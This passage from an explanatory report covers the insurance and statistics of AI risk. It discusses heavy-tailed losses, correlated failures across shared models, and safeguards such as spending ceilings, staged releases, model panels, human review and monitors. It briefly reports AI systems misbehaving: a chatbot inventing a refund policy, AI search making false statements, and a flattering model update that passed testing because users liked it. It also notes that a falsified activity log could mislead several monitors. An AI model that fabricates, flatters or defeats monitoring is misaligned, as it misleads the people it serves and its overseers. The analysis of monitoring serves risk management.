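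The exponent was about the same for businesses, schools and universities, government agencies and medical institutions, and it stayed stable while the number of breaches rose sharply and then levelled off. Because the exponent is below 1, the total number of identities exposed grows faster than the number of breaches. Twice as many breaches would expose about 2.7 times as many identities, because a longer record is more likely to include an enormous breach.

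Maillart and Sornette attributed the heavy tail to differences in organisation size. The largest breaches grew roughly as S^1.3, where S is the number of employees, so a breach of more than V identities requires an organisation with a minimum size roughly proportional to V^(1/1.3). The share of organisations above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size. The chance of such a breach is therefore roughly proportional to V^(−1/1.3), or V^(−0.77), which is close to the measured exponent. The calculation assumes that a thief who gets in is about as likely to take a large share of the records as a small one, as their data suggested.

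AI losses could follow a similar pattern. Only three providers account for most deployments, and if a flaw in a foundation model can reach all of a provider's customers, the largest possible loss depends on the size of the largest provider.

An exposed identity is not a financial loss, and many stolen records are never used. But Chen and Wang also cite two studies, from 2019 and 2020, that found exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses.

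When the exponent a is this low, the average of n independent losses typically grows as n^(1/a − 1). With an exponent of 0.7, pooling 100 times as many losses typically makes the average about seven times as large. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) noted that researchers had not yet given insurers a proven way to judge when such risks are suitable for pooling. If the insurer limits each claim, pooling independent losses becomes beneficial again, but the customer bears any loss above the limit.

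### How one event can change the estimate

The Hill method is a standard way to estimate the exponent from only the largest losses. An analyst divides each loss above a threshold by that threshold and takes the natural logarithm of the result. The estimated exponent is 1 divided by the average of these logarithms.

Suppose a bank has had 19 losses above $100,000, and the natural logarithms of their ratios to that threshold average 0.8. The estimated exponent is 1/0.8, or 1.25, which implies a finite average loss. The bank then loses $1 billion, or 10,000 times the threshold, in a single fraud. The logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, so the average logarithm rises to 1.22 and the estimated exponent falls to 0.82, which implies an infinite average loss.

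*Semi-nonparametric Estimation of Operational Risk Capital with Extreme Loss Events* (2021) describes one international bank's loss records from 2008 to early 2017, in which the heavy tail in external fraud losses came mainly from Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. The researchers kept the event because the loss was genuine. Excluding it would have meant assuming that nothing similar could happen again, but keeping it let one crime determine most of the tail. External fraud also includes card fraud, which US regulators considered predictable enough to budget for, so the same category can contain both very steady losses and an extreme one.

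More data reduce this uncertainty only slowly. The standard error of the Hill estimate is about a/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. With 50 such losses and an estimate of 0.9, the 95% range is about 0.65 to 1.15, so the analyst can't tell whether the average is finite. To tell, the analyst would need about 310 losses above the threshold. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the largest 1% to 5% of a sample, so the full record would need 6,200 to 31,000 losses.

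This calculation assumes the losses are independent. If one faulty model caused 300 claims, an analyst who treated them as 300 separate events would be far too confident in the estimate.

### What insurers have recorded about AI

The insurer Allianz reported in July 2026 that clearly confirmed AI-related losses were still limited. The company says in *AI Risk* that AI rose from tenth to second in its 2026 survey of business risks, but would not rank among the main causes of loss based on claims data alone.

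Allianz gives two reasons for the gap. Insurers often can't prove that AI played a part in a loss, for example when criminals may have used it to write a phishing e-mail. Losses also tend to appear some time after companies adopt a technology. Both reasons are plausible, but today's low claims don't support them over the simpler explanation that the risk is modest. Allianz also sells insurance, so it benefits if customers worry about losses that haven't yet appeared.

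Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, looked at 14 insurance products and policy extensions that explicitly cover AI. None had a published claims history. Two of the specialist providers, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), had been selling cover for less than two years. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 but doesn't publish losses for that product. A companion study matched 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents to types of threat, but such records don't show how often insured companies make claims or how much they cost. There appears to be no public dataset for estimating a tail exponent for AI losses.

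Trout and colleagues found that their index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while their index of AI use grew by about 350% a year. Over those two years, incidents grew about fourfold and use about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The incident index also doesn't measure cost, so the risk of very large losses could be growing despite this fall.

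Insurers argue that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that the company is seeking at least $110 million.

A new record loss doesn't by itself show that the tail is getting heavier. With a constant exponent of 0.7, four times as many incidents would typically make the largest about seven times as big. The increase from a disputed air fare to $110 million is much greater, but Trout and colleagues chose these cases as examples, and the $110 million is the company's claim, not a court award. A better reason to expect larger losses is that companies now give AI agents authority to move money and change records.

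### Accumulation risk

Insurers worry less about one very expensive AI mistake than about accumulation risk, the risk that one cause triggers claims under many policies at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one company, but can't readily price a mistake by an AI provider that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" (discussed by Leung and colleagues). *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, 2026) reports that Aon repeated the warning in November 2026.

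Such a risk is hard to price even if it is unlikely. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use AI agents, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of making a $2 million claim. The insurer expects to pay $20 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $6 million.

Now add a 1-in-200 chance each year that a faulty model brings a $2 million claim from half of the companies. This raises the expected cost by only $5 million a year. But in the year it happens the insurer owes an extra $1 billion, as much as 50 years of ordinary claims. If it keeps $1 billion available, and investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $80 million a year:

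| Annual cost per policy | Without the shared fault | With the shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary claims | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected claims from the shared fault | – | $5,000 |
| Cost of extra capital | – | $80,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | $105,000 |

The price rises more than fivefold, although expected claims rise by only a quarter. A global reinsurer, which insures other insurers, could offer the cover more cheaply because the same capital could also support unrelated risks such as hurricanes. But if AI failures affected many kinds of insurance at once, the reinsurer would lose some of that advantage.

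Leung and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by applying standard tests of insurability. Failures at a foundation model provider break the assumption that losses are independent, and they think customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. None of the products they examined covered such losses across many insurers. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), an earlier report for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, instead found that the main obstacles were the size of possible losses and insurers' difficulty in checking how well customers manage their AI.

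Claims can also accumulate without a shared technical fault. Trout and colleagues point out that a court ruling could expand the liability of many companies at once, even if they use different models and made unrelated mistakes. They say that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

### Exclusions and low limits

Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, meaning policies that were written without AI in mind and neither clearly include nor clearly exclude it.

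Some insurers have responded by excluding AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to US insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from 1 January 2026. It is uncertain how broadly these exclusions apply. Leung and colleagues counted only three of their 55 types of AI threat as clearly excluded, but noted that a court could interpret the exclusions' phrase "arising out of" much more broadly. A separate exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley applies to 39 of the 55.

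Other insurers, including QBE, MSIG and Beazley, were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to an August 2026 Reuters report cited in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026).

Insurers that explicitly cover AI tend to set low limits. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. A limit caps the loss on one policy but not the number of policies that one fault can affect, so insurers also exclude some failures by AI providers, such as large outages.

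Errors that originate in the model are harder to exclude. To reject a claim on this basis, the insurer has to show that the provider's model was at fault, not the customer's prompt, data or software. Trout and colleagues say this could require rerunning the original prompts on the model alone, and that the exclusion is effectively unenforceable unless customers keep detailed logs.

These measures protect the insurer by leaving more of the loss with its customers, who may not know they are uninsured, without making the underlying failure less costly. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks. Over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, but this is weak evidence that they would pay the much higher price of covering a shared fault.

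### How researchers produced the 2026 warnings

Leung and colleagues compared the 55 threats with 26 insurance products, policy types and exclusions, which gives 1,430 combinations. They found a public position on 461 of these. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in about 53% of those cases, excluded it in 20%, and were unclear in the rest. The researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, so they describe the share covered as an upper limit. The percentages also weight rare and common threats equally. The results are useful evidence of what insurers advertise, but not of how large or likely losses are. The researchers declared no financial interest in the insurers they studied.

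Trout and colleagues give the largest figure, describing an AI disaster that does about $100 billion in direct damage and costs the US economy several trillion dollars over five years. They assume the $100 billion rather than estimating it from past AI losses, and they give no probability for it. They call for research that explores such scenarios in detail.

They refer to models of cyber catastrophes for the wider economic damage, and compare the effects with those of the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which insurers withdrew terrorism cover, grounding aircraft and halting construction projects. By their own figures, those attacks caused about $56 billion in losses of life and property and about $150 billion in total, less than three times as much. Several trillion dollars would be at least 20 times the direct damage in the AI scenario. The ratio after 2001 could have been higher without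 government intervention, which limited the economic damage, but the comparison alone doesn't support a multiple of 20.

Trout and colleagues also estimate that without adequate insurance, slower adoption of AI could cost the United States about $200 billion in output over a decade. AIUC calculated this by comparing two scores for the country's AI readiness, 0.79 and 0.71, in an International Monetary Fund model and assuming that the benefits of AI change in proportion to the score. The result depends on AIUC's judgement of how much of the score insurance can affect.

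In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report based on 50 interviews. Cueto reports that 36 were with Zurich executives and 14 with outside specialists. The report sorts AI risks into four zones, from limited losses that existing insurance could cover to systemic ones whose scale nobody can determine in advance. It also distinguishes dependence on a common provider from similarities between separate systems, such as similar training data or ways of making decisions. This distinction is consistent with the experiments in which different models made the same mistakes. But the interviews are evidence of what insurance professionals believe, mostly at one company, and can't establish how often such failures will occur.

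The amounts in these discussions come from very different kinds of evidence:

| Amount | Event | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $25 million | Theft from the engineering firm Arup through a deepfake video call in 2024 | Actual loss, from criminal use of AI |
| At least $110 million | Solar company's case against Google | Claim in a lawsuit |
| Over $460 million | Knight Capital's trading loss | Actual loss, without AI |
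| Tens of billions of dollars | US losses from the CrowdStrike outage | Estimate cited by Trout and colleagues for a real event, without AI |
| About $100 billion | Direct damage from an AI disaster | Scenario |
| Several trillion dollars | Lost US output after such a disaster | Scenario |

Of the actual losses, those from the CrowdStrike outage come closest to what insurers mean by accumulation risk.

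### Are the warnings overblown?

Some people in the insurance industry see the warnings as part of a campaign to sell new AI policies, according to PYMNTS's summary of a Financial Times article. AIUC, which employs the lead author of the July report, sells such policies. Other contributors work for Aon, QBE and Generali, which would profit from a larger insurance market, and for OpenAI and Anthropic, which would benefit if insurance encouraged companies to use their models. According to the report, being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with all of its claims. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, told the Financial Times that businesses can't adopt AI "unless they know the risk has been quantified and managed".

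These interests are a reason to examine the figures closely, but they don't show that the warnings are wrong. Insurers that exclude AI give up premiums, so their concern is probably genuine. But an exclusion is weak evidence of a large expected loss, since an insurer may refuse a risk just because it can't estimate it.

Insurers have sometimes judged rare disasters well with little data, though they failed to price terrorism properly before 2001. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers once estimated one serious accident per 400 years of operation by a single reactor, while a government report at the time estimated one per 20,000. A later study found the insurers were roughly right. But they could inspect a small number of reactors that changed slowly, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months.

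Sceptics can point out that the shared vulnerabilities and failures between agents that Trout and colleagues describe had not caused a catastrophic loss by July 2026. Leung and colleagues suggest stronger evidence for either side. If a serious failure at an AI provider caused losses at many insured companies without much disruption to the insurance market, accumulation risk would be smaller than they think. Their view would gain support if insurers began to set separate limits on losses from a single provider.

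## What stops a shared error from adding up?

The averaging argument assumes that each loss is small, that errors are independent, and that someone stops a fault before it affects many decisions. A company can largely keep losses small and stop faults early by limiting its total exposure and releasing changes in stages. Making errors independent is harder, because extra models and human reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. Being able to reverse decisions also helps, but only while the harm can still be undone.

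### Limits on total exposure

An automatic limit keeps the total loss small even if nobody knows what has gone wrong. Knight Capital, which lost $460 million in 45 minutes, had no firm-wide limit that could block its orders. If the loss had grown evenly, at about $10.2 million a minute, a stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

Steady growth in the loss is only an approximation, because Knight's own orders moved prices. If prices moved in proportion to the number of shares Knight had traded, as assumed earlier, the first five minutes would have cost about $6 million. If prices moved with the square root of that number, a common assumption among traders, the cost would have been about $17 million. Both figures assume a steady flow of orders, and a burst at the opening would have made them higher.

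Small losses from a shared error can add up even when each decision stays within its limit, so the total needs a ceiling too. Suppose a shop lets its AI agents refund up to €100 without approval. On a normal day they pay 2,000 refunds averaging €50, or €100,000 in all. A faulty prompt then makes them approve all 10,000 requests they receive, and they pay out €500,000 a day without exceeding the limit on any refund. A daily ceiling of €130,000 across all the agents would stop payments at that amount, though some customers with valid claims would have to wait. If each of 100 agents had its own ceiling of €5,000 instead, together they could still pay out €500,000.

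Such a ceiling is practical because independent refunds add up to a steady total, so a normal day rarely reaches it. But a ceiling based on past totals can't detect a flaw that those totals already include. It would have missed the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, which could produce much the same total of excessive demands every year. A limit on payments also doesn't stop software from wrongly refusing to pay.

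Some limits work only if a monitor checks often enough. In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, a fault will push a trading agent to its borrowing limit in 20 seconds. The monitor's readings are noisy, so it needs about 35 of them to establish that something is wrong. That takes about 3.5 seconds if it takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, but more than 17 minutes if it takes one every 30 seconds. By their formula, the monitor must take a reading at least every 0.57 seconds. A rule that blocks any order above the limit avoids this delay because it doesn't have to establish whether the agent is faulty.

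### Staged releases

A staged release sends a change to a small group first, so that engineers can stop a fault before it affects many decisions. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed more than 8 million computers. If the company had first sent it to 1% of them and waited, about 80,000 would have crashed, and engineers would almost certainly have noticed.

Subtler faults need a larger trial. Suppose software is normally wrong 1% of the time, and engineers want any increase to be four times the standard error, so that they will rarely mistake it for chance. They need to check this many decisions:

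| Error rate after the change | Decisions to check |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | About 1,600 |
| 1.5% | About 6,300 |
| 1.1% | About 158,000 |

If the increase in the error rate is half as large, engineers need four times as many decisions to detect it. They also have to find out which decisions were wrong, and a lender may not know that for months.

A trial can also measure the wrong thing or end too soon. OpenAI's flattering update passed its trial because users liked it. Anthropic's routing fault affected under 1% of requests for more than three weeks, until a routine change raised that share to 16%. Knight installed its new code in stages and missed one of its eight servers. The staged installation didn't reveal the mistake because no orders used the new code until 1 August.

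A company that builds agents on another firm's model may not control when the model changes. Nagaraj and Lee recommend revalidating an agent whenever the supplier updates the model. Revalidation protects the company only if it can keep using the old version until it has finished testing.

### Using several models

A company can try to make errors more independent by using several models. It can divide its cases among them, which limits how many decisions a flaw in one model affects, or have them all judge the same case and combine their answers.

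Turkmen and colleagues proved that if errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model can improve the panel more if it fails on different questions. They tested this with 12 models on medical questions converted to yes-or-no form. Choosing models by accuracy alone gave an error rate of 17.0%. A method that also considered how the models' errors overlapped gave 16.3% with five models.

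Another method favoured accurate models but penalised any whose answers resembled those of models already chosen. Its error rate levelled off at about 17.3% because it soon added weak models such as GPT-4.1-nano, which was right only 66.8% of the time. In one run, the best single model was wrong 16.9% of the time, so even a well-chosen panel removed only a small share of the errors.

### Training models that fail separately

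In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. This matters where one correct model is enough to prevent harm. For example, a company might send a payment only if every model approves it, or an applicant might need only one of several lenders to say yes.

The simplest method is to train each model on separate data. If each independently has a 10% chance of being wrong about a particular case, three models have a 0.1% chance (0.1³) of all being wrong. But this takes three times as much data.

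Cohen and colleagues proved that extra data is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, and the developer has 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that none of them comes from the group. If so, every model trained on those examples lacks the information to recognise the group's members, and all the models may reject the same person. Reducing the 37% chance to 1% takes about 4,600 examples in total, and each further hundredfold reduction takes only about 4,600 more. Training more models on the original 1,000 examples wouldn't help. The researchers warn that in cases like these, running several models without independent data offers "false security".

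Other errors come from random choices during training, and here a developer can reuse the data. The proof requires a stable training method. If the developer repeats the training on a new sample but keeps the random choices the same, the prediction for any given case must stay the same with probability at least 1 − ρ. (This ρ measures instability, not error correlation.) Write q for the chance that one model is wrong about the case, which must be below one half. If the developer trains k models on the same data with different random choices, the chance that all of them are wrong is at most

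(2q + √ρ)^k

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. With q at 10%, ρ at 1% and three models, the bound is 2.7%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. This guarantee is much weaker than the 0.1% from separate data, and it is also expensive. Apart from constants and a slowly changing factor, the data that a stable method needs grows at least as fast as 1/ρ², which is 10,000 when ρ is 1%. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider separate data more practical unless the developer needs stability for another reason.

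Companies that adapt the same foundation model can also be more likely to all get the same case wrong, even if each uses its own data for the adaptation. Suppose a foundation model is equally likely to be good or poor. Each model adapted from a good one has a 1% chance of being wrong about a case, and each model adapted from a poor one has a 39% chance, so the average is 20%. Three models adapted from separate foundation models are all wrong 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time. Three adapted from the same one are all wrong (0.01³ + 0.39³)/2, or about 3%, of the time.

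The proofs cover yes-or-no classification, so they don't directly apply to agents that carry out long tasks.

### When a more accurate shared model is better

Making errors independent may reduce accuracy. In the earlier example, 10,000 agents share a model that is wrong 0.9% of the time on ordinary days but gets every decision wrong on one day in 1,000. Each error costs €100. The agents could instead use less accurate models whose errors are completely independent.

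The shared model's expected loss is €1.00 per agent, so by that measure it is better if the independent models are wrong more than 1% of the time. Its expected shortfall over the worst 1% of days is €10.81 per agent. The independent models' errors still average out on those days, so by this measure they are better until their error rate reaches almost 11%. (With only 10,000 agents, some ordinary variation remains and the threshold is about 10%.)

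In the common-shock formula, a shared model has an ordinary loss μ and, with probability q, an additional shock loss M. Its expected loss is μ + qM, and it is better than independent models by this measure if that is less than their average loss. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1 − τ of cases, where τ is the tail level. If q is no larger than 1 − τ, the shared model's expected shortfall is μ + qM/(1 − τ), and it is better by this measure if that is less than the independent models' average loss.

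No company could easily obtain 10,000 unrelated models. A more realistic alternative is ten models, each wrong 2% of the time on ordinary days and each with its own 1-in-1,000 chance per day of failing completely. If those failures are unrelated, the losses per agent are:

| Measure | One shared model, 0.9% ordinary errors | Ten models, 2% ordinary errors | Fully independent errors, 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
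| Expected loss | €1.00 | €2.10 | €2.00 |
| Average of the worst 5% of days | €2.88 | €3.96 | €2.00 |
| Average of the worst 1% of days | €10.81 | €11.80 | €2.00 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% of days | €100.00 | €12.24 | €2.00 |

On the worst 1% of days, the ten models do slightly worse than the single one. Each complete failure affects only a tenth of the agents, but failures happen ten times as often, and nearly all of them still fall within the worst 1% of days. The ten models do better only on the most extreme of those days. A company that could survive losing €120,000 in a day but not €1 million should prefer the ten models, even though they double its expected loss.

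Using ten models offers no protection against a cause that can make all ten fail. Measured correlations between different companies' models are a reason not to assume their failures are unrelated.

### Human review

A human reviewer whose mistakes differ from the software's can restore some independence. If the software gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong and a reviewer independently catches 90% of those errors, only 10 get through. If the same reviewer approves 80% of cases without checking them, 82 get through.

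Reed and colleagues warn that people who approve an AI's suggestions may eventually do so without using their own judgement. They cite an experiment by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in which people followed advice they knew came from an AI even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. Asking the AI to explain itself may not help because, as Reed and colleagues note, its explanation may have no connection to how it reached the decision.

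Reviewers can also all make the same mistake. If they all see the same risk score before opening a file, a wrong score biases them all in the same direction. If they all apply the same wrong rule, as Dutch officials and judges did, adding reviewers doesn't correct the error. They may also all be rushed, because a fault that produces many bad decisions at once leaves less time to review each one.

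Suppose staff can check 500 of the company's 10,000 decisions a day and catch 90% of the errors they see. On the day when every decision is wrong, they prevent 450 errors and reduce the loss from €1 million to €955,000. More staff would help, but with diminishing returns. In a simulation, Nagaraj and Lee measured the loss that only one session in 100 exceeds. Adding a unit of review capacity reduced that loss by $4,056 when there was almost no capacity, but by only $589 when there was already plenty.

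Review prevents much more loss when it is used as an alarm than when it is used only to correct individual decisions. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 randomly chosen decisions, spread evenly over the day. On the day when every decision is wrong, the first five checks all find errors. The chance of that on an ordinary day is about one in 17 billion. By then the software has made about 1,000 decisions and lost €100,000. Stopping it saves €900,000, twenty times as much as correcting 450 decisions. But this works only if the reviewer can recognise the errors, which is more likely if the reviewer judges each case before seeing the software's answer.

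Automated monitors can share errors too, so the earlier formula for correlated errors applies to them. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, averaging five monitors reduces the variance by only 16%, and averaging any number of monitors can't reduce it by more than 20%. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of five monitors that all read the same activity log, so one falsified log misleads them all.

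### Reversing decisions

Reversing a decision can shrink a loss after it has happened. For example, a benefits agency can restore a payment that it wrongly stopped. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the recoverable share of a loss by multiplying the chance of detecting it in time by the chance of then correcting it. If both are 90%, 81% of the loss is recoverable and 19% remains.

Recovery may protect a company least when the company needs it most. In one simulation, an attack on an agent reduces the recoverable share from 85% to 25%, so the unrecovered share rises fivefold. The attack also makes harmful actions more frequent and more damaging. A calculation that treated these effects as unrelated gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulated average was $1,775. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how an average recovery rate can overstate the protection.

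Past failures also suggest that reversing an error often undoes only part of the harm. The exchange let most of Knight's trades stand, and withdrawing CrowdStrike's file didn't restart the computers that had already crashed. Dutch families received compensation years after the tax authority's demands had pushed them into debt.

### Can monitoring prevent irreversible harm?

Nagaraj and Lee claim that no amount of monitoring works against irreversible harm across many agents. They say the only measures that work are preventing the harmful action, for example by removing an agent's permission to take it, and exposing fewer agents to the same shock.

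Suppose each agent could permanently delete a customer's records, at a cost θ of €10,000. A shock occurs on one day in 1,000, so q is 0.001, and makes each exposed agent delete the records with probability φ of 10%. Write g for the share of agents exposed to the shock and c for the share of deletions that prevention makes impossible. If no deletions happen on ordinary days, their Theorem 2.11 gives, for a very large number of agents,

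expected shortfall per agent = θgφ(1 − c) × q/(1 − τ)

If every agent is exposed and no deletions are prevented, the loss over the worst 1% of days is €100. Exposing only half the agents reduces it to €50. Making 90% of the deletions impossible reduces it to €10, and doing both reduces it to €5.

Monitoring doesn't appear in the formula because Nagaraj and Lee assume that it acts only after the deletion. The theorem's claim about monitoring follows directly from that assumption. In their discussion of a single agent, they acknowledge that review can partly replace prevention if it can block the action beforehand. In the example, blocking 90% of the deletions would have the same effect as making 90% of them impossible.

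In one of their simulations, reviewers can block irreversible actions and have a 90% chance of stopping each harmful action they examine. That may not be enough. In another of their examples, irreversible transfers of at least $50,000 produce an expected shortfall (the average loss over the worst 1% of sessions) of $147,979 per session, against a tolerance of $2,500. These transfers happen in fewer than 1% of sessions, so blocking a given share of them reduces the expected shortfall by the same share. Blocking 90% would leave about $14,800, and meeting the tolerance would require blocking about 98%. On these illustrative numbers, reviewing actions before they happen could in principle replace prevention, but the review would have to be extremely reliable.

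Whether an agent's action fits the assumption depends largely on how the company has set up the system:

| Action | When monitoring comes too late | What would let a check come first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paying an outside account | The bank makes an irrevocable transfer at once | A holding period or a second approval |
| Deleting data | No other copy exists | Delayed deletion |
| Disclosing confidential data | The agent can send messages outside the company freely | A filter that holds suspicious messages |
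| Trading shares | Each completed trade is final | A limit that the system checks before each order |

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Nagaraj and Lee call it prevention when a company sends irreversible actions through a separate process with its own authorisation. Many people would call that human review. Either way, the agent has to wait for a decision, and the person making it can still defer to the software.

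The theorem also assumes that the shock is a single event, so it doesn't account for monitoring that could stop a series of irreversible actions partway through. If 10,000 agents would delete records at a steady rate over a day, stopping them after an hour would prevent 23 of every 24 deletions. Knight couldn't reverse most of its trades either, but stopping after five minutes would have prevented most of its loss.
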